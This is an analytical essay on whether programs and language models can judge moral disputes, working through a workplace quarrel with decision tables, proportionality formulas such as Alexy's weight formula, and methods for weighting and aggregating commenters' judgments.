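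Even a vague sentence about the past can affect a verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) added lines such as "They've done this kind of thing before" to posts that language models then judged. Six kinds of persuasive addition, two of them about past behavior, changed 10.8 percent of verdicts, compared with 7.5 percent for trivial edits. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that some of these changes may be reasonable responses to new evidence.

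The next table applies Munir and colleagues' decision table to Lee's absence, adding one earlier event in each row. The encoder reads "harm" as unjustified harm. The last event is not in the original case.

| Event added | Harm | Intent | Verdict on Lee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee stays at home on Saturday, and the business loses a $900 order | no | yes | NTA |
| He had told Dana that he would come in | yes | yes | YTA |
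| He had already worked four unpaid Saturdays | yes | yes | YTA |
| A colleague had refused and lost shifts, as Lee knew | no | yes | NTA |
| That colleague had asked for fewer shifts, as Lee also knew | yes | yes | YTA |

The verdict changes three times, although Lee does the same thing in every row. Each change comes from the encoder's view of whether he wronged anyone, since the decision table has no rule about promises or threats. The third row is the most debatable. Four unpaid Saturdays make Lee's absence easier to forgive, and Dana arguably owes him some gratitude for them. But the harm entry must be either yes or no, and another encoder might have changed it to no in this row.

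The forum's INFO label lets people ask for missing details, but Munir and colleagues' table always returns one of the other four verdicts. A program could instead ask questions before judging. Using Ross's duties, it could ask whether either person had made a promise, wronged the other or done the other a favor. Those questions would probably reveal Lee's promise and his four Saturdays. They could easily miss the colleague, whose lost shifts created no duty between Lee and Dana but gave a reason to doubt that Lee's promise bound him.

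## Can proportionality be calculated without a common scale?

Even if the encoder has recorded Lee's promise, his four unpaid Saturdays and the colleague's lost shifts, the program still has to decide whether posting his private messages to 30 staff was too much. That judgment requires comparing two things, and people use the word "proportionality" for at least four different comparisons.

| Comparison | One side | The other side | Question about Dana's posting |
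| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm and benefit | the harm an act does | the good it does | Did the business gain more than Lee lost? |
| Defence and threat | the harm a defender does | the harm the defender is trying to prevent | What was Lee about to do to Dana? |
| Punishment and wrong | how severe the punishment is | how serious the wrong was, and how far the person was to blame | Did Lee deserve this for staying away? |
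| A limit on a right and its aim | how much of the right someone loses | how much the aim would suffer without the limit | Did running the business require this much of Lee's privacy? |

The lost $900 order belongs in only one of these comparisons. Posting the messages can't bring the order back, so the $900 is neither a benefit of the posting nor a threat that it averts. The $900 does count if the posting is a punishment, because the loss is part of what Lee did. But then the program also has to include the fact that Lee said yes under threat, which makes him less to blame.

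Even within punishment there are two questions, which the penal theorist Andrew von Hirsch separated: whether worse wrongs get harsher penalties, and how harsh penalties should be overall. A ranking of wrongs settles only the first. For example, a workplace could punish every wrong with public humiliation, humiliate people more severely for worse wrongs, and still be too harsh overall.

### Subtracting the harm from the good

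The doctrine of double effect, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord programmed in their calculus, includes a test of harm against benefit. In their version, an act with good and bad effects is permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. The act is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its net utility is greater than some positive number γ (gamma).
3. The agent intends good effects and no bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
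5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not have to act at all.

Proportionality, the second condition, requires the net gain to exceed a threshold, γ. In the trolley simulations, γ is 0.5 and each death counts as −1. Turning the trolley saves two people and kills one, for a net gain of 1, so it passes. Pushing a man onto the track to stop the trolley has the same net gain, so it passes too. It fails only the fourth condition, because his death is the means of saving the others. The program leaves out the fifth condition, which requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would have preferred.

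The 2019 restatement by Govindarajulu and colleagues requires the good to outweigh the bad "by a large amount". Subtraction does not express this well when the numbers grow:

| Saved | Killed | Saved minus killed | Saved divided by killed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,001 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.001 |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1.5 |

The first two rows have the same net value, so no choice of γ can permit one and forbid the other. Yet the good hardly seems much greater than the harm when 1,000 people are killed to save 1,001. A designer could instead require the ratio to be at least 2. That would separate the first two rows, but it would also forbid the third, which saves 500 more people than it kills. Requiring both a minimum difference and a minimum ratio would leave the designer with two thresholds to defend.

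Govindarajulu and Bringsjord remark that, for computational purposes, the exact number of people on the main track doesn't matter as long as it is greater than one. This holds when there is one person on the other track and γ is 0.5, but not when the number on the other track can also vary.

Whether an action meets the threshold also depends on the units. If a death counted as −0.4, the original rescue would have a net value of 0.4 and fail. The result also depends on the time horizon chosen, because the formula adds up utilities at every moment up to that horizon. A program with a horizon of ten moments will count the same net gain roughly ten times but still compare the total with 0.5.

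Lives can all be counted in one unit, but to apply this test to Dana's case, a designer would have to assign one number to Lee's exposure and another to whatever the business gained.

### Comparing harms without numbers

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, try to assess proportionality without such numbers. They criticise an earlier double-effect program by Berreby and colleagues for measuring proportionality only by the number of lives saved. In their own system, the designer states directly which facts are proportional to which others. One fact is proportional to another if it is less important or about as important. The order matters, since it is proportionate to strike someone who is trying to kill you, but not to try to kill someone who has struck you.

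The relation is also transitive, so if an insult is proportional to a blow and a blow is proportional to a killing, then an insult is proportional to a killing. Transitivity is reasonable for "less important", but it causes problems for "about as important". Suppose that showing Lee's messages to one person is proportional to what Dana stood to lose. Showing them to two people is about as bad as showing them to one, showing them to three is about as bad as showing them to two, and so on. By transitivity, showing them to 30 staff or even 30,000 strangers is also proportional. A designer can avoid this by dropping "about as important", which leaves an ordinary ranking.

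Most acts have several effects, so the system also needs a rule for comparing a set of harms with a set of benefits. Bonnemains and colleagues consider two:

- **Each for one:** every harm is proportional to at least one benefit.
- **One for each:** for every benefit, at least one harm is proportional to it.

Bonnemains and colleagues test these rules on a military drone sent to destroy an enemy launcher that threatens an allied ammunition factory. A missile is heading for a supply shed near some civilians, and the drone could block it but would not survive. If the drone carries on, the civilians are harmed, but the drone survives and protects the factory. They assume that the harm to the civilians is proportional to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. Carrying on therefore passes the first rule, because the only harm is proportional to one of the benefits, but fails the second,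 because no harm is proportional to the drone's survival.

Neither rule seems right. The first checks each harm separately, so it never adds harms together. If showing the messages to any one colleague is proportional to some benefit, then so is showing them to all 30. Under the second rule, an extra benefit can make an action fail. Carrying on would pass if the factory's safety were the only benefit, but it fails when the drone's survival is added.

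Bonnemains and colleagues accept that their proportionality relation depends on the situation and on personal convictions. Their program at least shows where those convictions enter, which in this example is the ranking of civilians against a factory.

### Alexy's Weight Formula

In *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy uses an arithmetic formula with only three grades on each scale. He was answering critics such as Jürgen Habermas, who thought judges have no rational standards for weighing one right against another. In German constitutional law, a limit on a right must be suitable, meaning it serves its aim; necessary, meaning no milder limit would serve the aim equally well; and proportionate in a narrower sense, meaning the aim is important enough to justify the limit. Alexy's formula covers only this last test.

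Alexy starts from his Law of Balancing, under which the more a decision harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He grades harm as light, moderate or serious. For example, requiring health warnings on cigarette packets interferes lightly with the producers' freedom to do business, while a total ban on tobacco would interfere seriously. Because the health risks of smoking are great, the warnings are easily justified.

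The formula builds up in three steps.

1. Let Ii be how seriously a decision interferes with principle i. Let Ij be how seriously principle j would suffer without that decision. Both are now losses, one actual and one hypothetical, so they can use the same grades, with light = 1, moderate = 2 and serious = 4. The weight of i against j in this case is Ii / Ij.
2. Some principles matter more than others in any case. The right to life, for instance, has more weight than the general freedom to do as one likes. Alexy multiplies each side by an abstract weight, W, which can also be 1, 2 or 4.
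3. The predicted effects may be uncertain, and a more serious interference requires more certainty about the facts behind it. Alexy multiplies each side by a reliability, R, which is 1 if the factual assumptions are reliable, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false.

This gives the full formula:

W(i,j) = (Ii × Wi × Ri) / (Ij × Wj × Rj)

If the result is above 1, principle i prevails and the interference with it is disproportionate. If it is below 1, principle j prevails. If it is exactly 1, the principles are tied and balancing does not determine the outcome.

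Alexy's main example concerns *Titanic*, a satirical magazine that called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court in Düsseldorf ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 German marks. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free expression, because it could discourage the magazine from publishing such work. The abstract weights and reliabilities cancel out here, so only the two intensities matter.

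| Insult | Interference with free expression | Harm to the officer without damages | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "born murderer" | serious (4) | moderate (2) | 4/2 = 2, no damages |
| "cripple" | serious (4) | serious (4) | 4/4 = 1, a tie |

The first insult was part of a running joke in which the magazine gave absurd birth names to several people, including the federal president, whom it called a "born citizen". The Court therefore rated the harm as moderate at most. It rated the second insult as a serious humiliation, found no flaw in the lower court's balancing and upheld the damages. The Court stated these grades in words, and the numbers come from Alexy's general scale.

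Alexy thinks the second insult was worse than serious, but the scale stops at 4. He allows a finer scale that splits each grade into three, giving nine grades from 1 to 256. Splitting them again would produce grades such as "seriously slightly moderate" that nobody could understand or justify.

He doubles the numbers at each step because he thinks interference with a right gets harder to justify as it gets worse. On the nine-grade scale, life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub would give 256/1 = 256. If the grades ran from 1 to 9 and the formula subtracted instead of dividing, the result would be only 8. That view is a reason for the numbers to grow faster at the top, but not for doubling them rather than, say, tripling them.

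### What the two sides have in common

An insult and a payment of 12,000 marks have no obvious unit in common. The US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia compared such weighing to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Alexy replies that judges need only compare how important each is from the point of view of the constitution, and can use the three grades to express the answer. Judges often disagree about this importance, but he thinks arguing about the correct answer already assumes a common point of view.

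Critics call the problem incommensurability, a word that can have two meanings. Silva Sampaio (2026), in *Los límites conceptuales de la fórmula positivista del peso de David Duarte*, a Spanish-language article on a rival version of the formula, follows the philosopher Ruth Chang in separating them. Two things are incommensurable if no common unit measures them precisely, and incomparable if not even a rough comparison between them is true.

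Even if critics are right that rights have no common unit, it doesn't follow that courts can't compare them. There is no common unit of creativity for Mozart and Michelangelo either, but Mozart was clearly more creative than a talentless painter. If that painter improved a little at a time until he was as good as Michelangelo, it would be odd for one small improvement to make him impossible to compare with Mozart. This suggests that Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared too.

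Chang also thinks that two things can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. Someone torn between a career in law and one as a clarinettist would probably still be torn if the legal job paid slightly more. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the extra pay would have made law the better choice. Alexy's coarse grades fit this fairly well, because cutting the award against *Titanic* from 12,000 marks to 11,900 would leave it a serious interference, and the tie would remain.

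Alexy's reply is harder to use outside a court. Strangers judging Dana on a forum have no constitution to interpret. They could judge from a moral point of view instead, and those who argue over whether she overreacted do seem to assume that the question has a right answer. But the German court also has precedents on what counts as a serious interference with speech, while a designer who wants to grade breaches of privacy between colleagues has much less to work from.

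### What the numbers add to the ranking

Even if everyone agrees on the grades, someone has to turn them into numbers. The legal scholar Niels Petersen objected that light, moderate and serious only rank interferences, so an arbitrary choice of numbers can decide the case. In *On Apples and Oranges*, Borowski defends Alexy by arguing that a court needs to know only which side is weightier, not by how much, and that the numbers just illustrate the result.

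Borowski is right about the simple formula, Ii / Ij. A serious interference outweighs a moderate one whether light, moderate and serious are scored 1, 2 and 4 or 1, 10 and 15. The full formula is different because it multiplies values. An example is a serious interference with a principle of light abstract weight, set against a moderate interference with a principle of moderate abstract weight, where the facts are certain on both sides.

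| Light, moderate, serious | Principle i: serious × light | Principle j: moderate × moderate | W(i,j) | Principle i |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 | ties |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.75 | loses |
| 1, 2, 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1.25 | wins |

Every row uses the same verbal judgements, so the choice of numbers alone changes the outcome. A ranking is enough when one side is at least as high as the other on every factor. When one side is higher on intensity and the other is higher on abstract weight, the result can depend on the spacing between the grades.

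Silva Sampaio gives the general test from measurement theory: a numerical statement is meaningful only if it stays true under any permissible rescaling of the numbers. For example, "twice as hot" fails for 20 and 10 degrees Celsius, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. If judges know only the order of the grades, any numbers in that order are permissible, and "principle i wins" fails the test. Borowski thinks that a three-step scale permits the formula's arithmetic. He concedes that the scale may go beyond a ranking, but considers it almost as easy to justify. However, the scale adds spacing between the grades, and the words "light", "moderate" and "serious" don't determine that spacing.

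The spacing also affects one of Alexy's own inferences, which works backwards from the German court's decision to uphold the criminal ban on cannabis. The ban certainly interfered with liberty, so Ri is 1. The court considered the legislature's factual assumptions no more than plausible, so Rj is 1/2. Even if the danger to public health was serious, which counts as 4, the health side comes to only 4 × 1/2 = 2. Since the court upheld the ban, the interference with liberty can't have been more than 2, which is moderate. But if serious counts as 3, the health side comes to at most 1.5, and the same reasoning implies that the court considered the interference light. Either way, the inference assumes that the court balanced correctly, so it can't be used to check whether it did.

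Sartor (2018) offers a better defence of the numbers in *A quantitative approach to proportionality*. He argues that people reason with rough quantities even when they have no numerals for them. Someone can see that one line is about twice as long as another without measuring either, and research suggests that other vertebrates also add and compare quantities in this way. Sartor thinks people use the same ability to weigh values, and that arithmetic therefore constrains their judgements. If so, a judge could have grounds for thinking that a serious intrusion is about twice as bad as a moderate one. But "about twice" could include both 1.5 times and 2.5 times, which are the ratios on the 1-2-3 and 1-2-5 scales. Rough quantities can therefore support a result of 8, but they are too imprecise to support a distinction between 0.75 and 1.25.

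Another option is to stop multiplying, as David Duarte does in a formula that Silva Sampaio criticises. Duarte drops the abstract weights and splits the rest into two tests. A limit on a right is proportionate if the gains divided by the losses and the certainty of the facts divided by the losses are both at least 1. The first test depends only on whether the gains have at least as high a grade as the losses, so the spacing between grades no longer matters.

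Silva Sampaio objects that nobody could justify distinctions between values as fine as Duarte's, which use nine grades for each quantity, from 1 to 256. That seems right, but three grades would work in the same way. The second test is harder to defend because it compares a degree of certainty with an amount of loss, so someone has to decide how much certainty is enough for a moderate loss.

### A language model as the judge of proportion

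A program can do the arithmetic easily, so most of the difficulty is in choosing the grades. A language model that chooses them has to recognize which facts make an interference serious or an aim important. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested a similar skill, though without Alexy's formula. They gave GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to write an assessment and predict whether the Court would find a violation.

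The Court's reasoning in such cases has four steps:

1. Did the state interfere with the applicant's freedom of expression?
2. Did the law provide for the interference?
3. Did the interference have a legitimate aim?
4. Was it necessary in a democratic society? This is where proportionality comes in.

Three senior law students compared the model's answers on 22 cases with the Court's own reasoning and rated each step from 1 to 5. They found the biggest shortcomings in the proportionality step with all three prompts, though the averages over all four steps were still high, between 3.95 and 4.45. The students' ratings were within one point of each other 87 percent of the time, but nearly all of them were near the top of the scale. After Raina and colleagues corrected for chance, agreement was close to zero (0.09, where 1 is perfect), so small differences between steps may not mean much.

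In one case, Turkish prison authorities had withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court found this proportionate, partly because outsiders could hide messages in a large pile of loose pages and staff could not reasonably check them all. Published books do not pose the same problem. The students compared two of the model's answers on this case, and both missed this reasoning and scored 2 on proportionality. In Alexy's terms, a model that overlooks the burden on prison staff will set Ij too low, and the formula will then give the wrong answer even if the arithmetic is correct.

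The model's predictions were right in 77 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the prompt, while always predicting a violation would have been right in 77 percent. Fuller reasoning was also almost uncorrelated with better predictions (0.08). Raina and colleagues had three newer or rival models rate the same answers, and found that they graded the proportionality step too generously. Having a second model check the first one's grades may therefore not help much where the grading is hardest.

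### Dana's posting in the formula

To apply the formula to Dana's case, the encoder must first specify why she posted the messages. If she wanted to make staff more reliable, principle i is Lee's privacy and principle j is the smooth running of the business. Ij then measures the harm the business would have suffered if she had not posted the messages, so it excludes the $900 order. If she actually wanted to punish Lee, this is the wrong comparison, and the formula has no term for how much he was to blame.

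Suppose privacy and the smooth running of the business have the same abstract weight, so the weights cancel out. Lee's exposure is certain, but it is only plausible that the posting would make anyone more reliable. The table gives two readings of what Dana did, and then a milder act in which she explains the missed order by sending the owner only the message where Lee promised to come in.

| Case | Lee's loss | Loss to the business if Dana does nothing | Reliability of that loss | 1-2-4 | 1-2-3 | 1-2-5 |
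| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posting, unfavorable reading | serious | light | 1/2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Posting, favorable reading | moderate | serious | 1/2 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.8 |
| One message to the owner | light | moderate | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the unfavorable reading, the posting is disproportionate on all three scales, and the single message is proportionate on all three. On the favorable reading, the posting ties, fails or passes depending on the number assigned to "serious". A carefully designed program could apply several scales and return a verdict only when they agree.

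The choice between the first two readings matters more than the choice of scale. Dana would say that the messages were mild and that missed shifts could ruin the business. Lee would say that 30 people whose hours depend on Dana have now read things he wrote in confidence.

The test of necessity may settle the case without any of this. Dana could have told the staff that anyone who misses a shift must give notice, without posting Lee's messages. If that would have protected the business just as well, the posting was unnecessary. The program would still need a judgement about how well each option works, but beyond that it would only have to compare how much each one intrudes on Lee's privacy, and the general reminder doesn't intrude at all.

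## What is lost when epistemic authority becomes one number

People who agree on every fact about Dana's posting may still disagree about whether it was a serious or a moderate intrusion. A program that collects their opinions must assign each one a weight. Munir and colleagues weight each comment by the quality of its reasoning, and they list this reduction to a single number among their system's limitations. For some questions, though, a single number is what a program needs.

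### When one number is enough

Take a plain yes-or-no fact, such as whether Lee told Dana that he would come in. Several people say what they remember, and each of them is right with a known probability p. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show that the group is most likely to get the right answer if each person's vote has the weight

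w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The formula comes from multiplying odds. Suppose yes and no are equally likely before anyone speaks. Someone who is right 90 percent of the time is nine times as likely to say yes when yes is true as when it is false, so their yes multiplies the odds of yes by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time multiplies the odds by 1.5. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so a program can add the weights on each side.

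| Says yes | Says no | Weight for yes | Weight for no | Chance that yes is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person with p = 0.9 | Five people with p = 0.6 | 2.20 | 2.03 | 54% |
| One person with p = 0.9 | Six people with p = 0.6 | 2.20 | 2.43 | 44% |

One good judge therefore outweighs five mediocre ones but not six. The mediocre judges are still worth consulting. In a group with two judges at 0.9 and three at 0.6, following one of the best judges gives the right answer 90.0 percent of the time, and a simple majority does so 87.7 percent of the time. The weighted vote reaches 92.7 percent, because it follows the two best judges when they agree and lets the other three break the tie when they don't. If everyone is equally accurate, the weights are equal and majority rule is the best method, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) also shows for groups of language models.

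This is a strong argument for a scalar, but it needs four assumptions:

- There is a fact to get right, and it doesn't depend on how the group decides.
- Yes and no are equally likely at the start.
- The judges make their mistakes independently.
- The program knows each judge's p.

Adding a constant to one side easily corrects unequal starting odds. Lack of independence is a bigger problem on r/AmItheAsshole, where all the commenters read the same post, usually written by one of the two people in the quarrel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* notes that shared evidence makes people's errors correlate even if they never speak to each other.

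*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how much this matters. If N judges are each right with probability p, and the average correlation between them is ρ, then the share of them who are right has the variance

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The average verdict of N independent judges would have a variance of p(1 − p)/N. By this measure, N judges whose verdicts have a pairwise correlation of ρ are equivalent to only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. When ρ is 0.2, a hundred commenters are equivalent to about 4.8 independent judges, and adding more commenters never raises that number above five.

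When judges' errors depend on one another, agreement can be evidence that the judges are wrong. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, exactly one of three judges is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which. If all three agree, they must all be wrong, and no set of fixed weights can produce that conclusion.

For a verdict on Lee, the hardest assumption to meet is that there is a correct answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standard that a society has already constructed is enough for jury theorems, so they don't require moral facts that exist independently of people. Shapley and Grofman suggest that where no correct choice exists, "correct" could mean whatever the majority of an infinitely large population would choose. But then p would measure how often someone agrees with that majority. Munir and colleagues can't use this definition because they built their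 system to avoid relying on popularity.

### How five scores become a weight

Munir and colleagues do not estimate p. GPT-5.1 instead scores each comment from 1 to 5 on justification, deliberation, ethical principle, fairness and non-bias, and the program combines the scores into two weights:

weight on harm and intent = (justification + deliberation) × non-bias

weight on empathy and apology = (ethical principle + fairness) × non-bias

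Each weight runs from 2 to 50. The weights are split because someone may reason well about facts but have poor emotional judgement. That is sensible, but the predicates don't divide that way. The system uses skill in moral reasoning to weight whether Lee apologised, which is a question of fact, and skill with evidence to weight whether the harm he did was *unjustified*, which is a moral question.

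Multiplication also gives very different comments the same weight:

| Comment | Justification | Deliberation | Non-bias | Weight on harm and intent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful argument from someone who sounds prejudiced | 5 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Bare assertion from someone who sounds fair | 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

A human reader might check the careful argument for slanted evidence and ask the other commenter for a reason, but the solver treats the two comments as equally good evidence. Munir and colleagues chose multiplication so that bias would suppress even a strong argument, and they describe a non-bias score of 1 as halving a comment's weight. The formula actually reduces the weight further, to a fifth of what the same comment would have with a score of 5.

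These weights are optimal only under strong assumptions about how often each commenter is right. If a comment with the top weight of 50 comes from someone who is right 90 percent of the time, then a comment with weight 10 would have to come from someone who is right 61 percent of the time, and one with weight 2 from someone who is right 52 percent of the time. The scores measure how a comment reads, and whether that tracks good judgement has to be tested.

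The optimal formula gives a weight of zero to someone who is right half the time, and a negative weight to someone who is usually wrong. Munir and colleagues' weights never fall below 2, so enough bad comments will always outweigh a good one, and their expert with weight 50 only ties with ten trolls of weight 5. If the trolls were guessing at random, their optimal weight would be zero, and they would not affect the result however many there were.

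### A verdict that only one commenter supports

Even with perfect weights, a solver without hard constraints can combine one person's view of harm with another's view of intent, because it in effect decides each predicate by a separate weighted vote.

Suppose three people whose judgments carry equal weight comment on Lee's absence. Anna thinks he deliberately let the business down. Ben thinks Lee harmed the business without meaning to and felt bad for Dana. Carla thinks he stayed away on purpose but did no unjustified harm, because he owed nobody a fifth unpaid Saturday. None of them thinks he apologised.

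| | Harm | Intent | Empathy | Verdict in the table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | yes | yes | no | YTA |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | NAH |
| Carla | no | yes | no | NTA |
| The system | yes | yes | no | YTA |

The system finds Lee in the wrong, but only Anna's comment implies this. Ben and Carla both clear him, for different reasons, and the system combines Ben's view of harm with Carla's view of intent to reach a verdict they both reject. Giving the comments unequal weights doesn't change the result as long as no single comment outweighs the other two combined.

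Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Majority votes on several connected statements can produce a set of answers that contradict each other, even though each voter is consistent. Here majorities accept that Lee did harm, that he did it intentionally and that he is not to blame, although everyone accepts the rule that intentional harm makes him blameworthy. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss the general theorem about such cases that they had proved two years earlier. For suitably connected statements, no procedure can do all of the following:

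1. accept any combination of consistent individual judgements;
2. treat all voters alike;
3. decide every statement by the same rule, using only the votes on that statement;
4. always return a complete and consistent set of answers.

Munir and colleagues avoid a contradiction by voting on the predicates and then applying the decision table to reach a verdict, which is known as a premise-based procedure. A conclusion-based procedure would count each person's verdict instead. The choice affects accuracy as well as consistency. Suppose three commenters each have a 70 percent chance of being right about whether Lee did harm and, independently, a 70 percent chance of being right about whether he intended it. Each blames Lee only if they think he did harm on purpose.

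| What is true | Voting on harm and intent is right | Voting on blame is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lee did harm on purpose | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Lee did harm by accident | 83.1% | 88.6% |

Voting separately on the predicates, harm and intent, is better than voting on the verdict at catching guilty people but worse at clearing those who did harm by accident. Most of the verdicts that Munir and colleagues' system changed went from NTA to YTA. They attribute the shift to the removal of herd behavior and to better comments, whose writers noticed gaps in posters' stories. Some of it may also come from the separate votes on harm and intent.

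A designer could give the solver some real work by adding a predicate for blame, with a hard constraint that Lee is to blame exactly when harm and intent are both true. Each comment would then also vote on blame. If every comment has weight 20, the possible answers have these costs (leaving out empathy and apology, which add the same amount to each):

| Harm | Intent | Blame | Total weight rejected |
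| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | yes | 80 |
| yes | no | no | 80 |
| no | yes | no | 80 |
| no | no | no | 100 |

The views of Anna, Ben and Carla tie as the answers with the lowest penalty, which seems a fair description of where their three comments leave the case. Two of these answers clear Lee, but a program that has to return only one might still return the one that blames him.

### Authority on which question, and how the person knows

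A single weight also hides which subjects a person knows about. For example, a shop worker might understand how managers use rotas but never have met Lee, while a friend of Lee's might know him well but never have worked shifts.

| Question | Shop worker is right | Lee's friend is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could Lee safely refuse? | 90% | 50% |
| Did Lee mean to lose the order? | 50% | 90% |
| Average | 70% | 70% |

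A program that weights people by their average accuracy gives the shop worker and the friend the same weight, so they tie whenever they disagree. If it breaks ties at random, it will be right 70 percent of the time on each question. With separate weights for each question, it would follow the shop worker on refusal and the friend on intent, and be right 90 percent of the time on both.

The program also needs information about how each person came by their belief. A colleague who heard Dana's request can say whether it sounded like a threat. Lee's friend may only be repeating what Lee told him, so giving both full weight could count Lee's account twice. A stranger who has only read the post could write a better-organised comment than either the colleague or the friend, and none of Munir and colleagues' five scores measures how a commenter knows what they claim.

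A personal stake can make someone's testimony less reliable in one way and more reliable in another. Lee has a motive to exaggerate the threat, but he had more reason than anyone to notice it. He also has a claim to be heard before anyone condemns him, even if he is a poor judge of his own conduct. No value of p expresses that claim, because judging him unheard would be unfair even if his testimony made the verdict no more accurate.

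Authority also depends on who is relying on it. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski adapts Joseph Raz's account of political authority to belief. Roughly, a doctor is an authority for Lee about his rash if Lee is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the doctor believes than by working it out himself. A dermatologist might judge the rash just as well on her own, so the same doctor need not be an authority for her. Authority is therefore a relation between the authority, the person who relies on them, and the question.

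Zagzebski also thinks that an authority's belief should replace Lee's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. Suppose the doctor is right 90 percent of the time and Lee 60 percent, and they disagree. Adding their weights gives an 86 percent chance that the doctor is right, while replacing Lee's reasons gives 90 percent. Adding is correct if Lee has independent evidence, but if he has only noticed symptoms that the doctor has already considered, it counts them twice. Jennifer Lackey objects that people who set aside all their own reasons cannot recognise when an authority has said something outrageous. Adding weights at least allows enough contrary evidence to overrule any authority.

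### Whether anyone is an authority on right and wrong

We can judge doctors by whether their patients recover, but it is less clear what would show that someone is good at moral judgement. Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that people who understand moral concepts, are trained to reason and have time to collect the facts should do better than others. GPT-5.1 checks comments for roughly these qualities. Sarah McGrath replies to such claims that we have little basis for identifying moral experts, even if they exist, because we can't check moral judgements against an independent standard the way we can check weather forecasts.

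Alison Hills raises a different doubt with the example of Eleanor, who stops thinking about whether it is wrong to eat meat and just accepts the word of a reliable friend who says it is. Even if Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong, she doesn't understand why, and Hills thinks understanding is what we usually want from moral thought. If so, a reader who accepts a verdict on Lee because a highly weighted commenter supports it is missing something, however accurate the weights are.

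These doubts are stronger for some predicates than others. Someone can be an expert on employment law, or on recognising when a person says yes out of fear, and a program can use that expertise without assuming that anyone is an expert on blame. A system that deferred to experts on the facts but left the final moral judgement open would avoid most of the objection.

### Credibility and prejudice

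Miranda Fricker introduced the term "testimonial injustice" in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) for cases where prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. A police officer who disbelieves a man because he is black does him this kind of wrong. An innocent mistake about someone's reliability isn't an injustice in Fricker's sense, so it matters why the credibility is low. Two comments with weight 10 look the same to the solver even if one scored badly because its argument was poor and the other because GPT-5.1 mistook the writer's dialect for bias. (Munir and colleagues' system does record the five scores, so an auditor could at least see which one was low.)

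Villa, Quaresmini and colleagues (2025), in *The Epistemic Dimension of Algorithmic Fairness*, propose a formal measure in which credibility depends on the hearer as well as the speaker:

credibility = reliability × social bias × relational adjustment.

The social bias term halves a speaker's credibility for each marginalised group they belong to. The relational adjustment then doubles it for each of those groups that the hearer also belongs to. In one example, a speaker with a reliability of 0.8 who belongs to two such groups gets a credibility of 0.8 from a hearer in both groups and 0.2 from a hearer in neither. A network is fair, on this definition, if every hearer gives each speaker a credibility equal to that speaker's reliability.

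The measure captures something that a single weight cannot. However, the halving is a modelling choice, and the definition of fairness requires knowing people's actual reliability. In the same example, Villa and colleagues assign reliability by educational level, with 0.8 for high, 0.6 for medium and 0.3 for low. This would treat a graduate who has never worked shifts as more reliable than an experienced shop worker without a degree, even on whether Lee could safely refuse.

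Their simulations also show that a good outcome doesn't prove that people got a fair hearing. They modelled a new technology spreading among 20 people, with a policymaker offering incentives. Everyone adopted it after seven rounds when all were equally credible, after eight when the early adopters were less credible than the rest, and after only six when the rest were less credible than the early adopters. Similarly, a program could reach the right verdict on Lee because it unfairly discounted someone who happened to be wrong.

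*Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) extends the approach to other wrongs by measuring each as the gap between an ideal condition and the actual one. Testimonial injustice is the gap between reliability and credibility. Testimonial smothering, a term from Kristie Dotson, is the gap between what someone could safely have said in better conditions and what they do say. The colleague who lost shifts might not comment at all, for fear that Dana would recognise the story, and better weights can't correct for a comment that was never made. Quaresmini and colleagues accept that their gaps don't capture everything wrong with such treatment, since disbelieving someone out of prejudice wrongs them as a knower, whatever else follows.

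Standpoint theorists go further and question what should earn credibility. Feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding argued that people's social position affects what they can know, and that those with less power are often better placed to understand how power works. An employee has to learn which of a manager's requests are safe to refuse, while the manager may never need to think about it. Most standpoint theorists hold that people gain this insight by reflecting on their situation, often together, rather than automatically.

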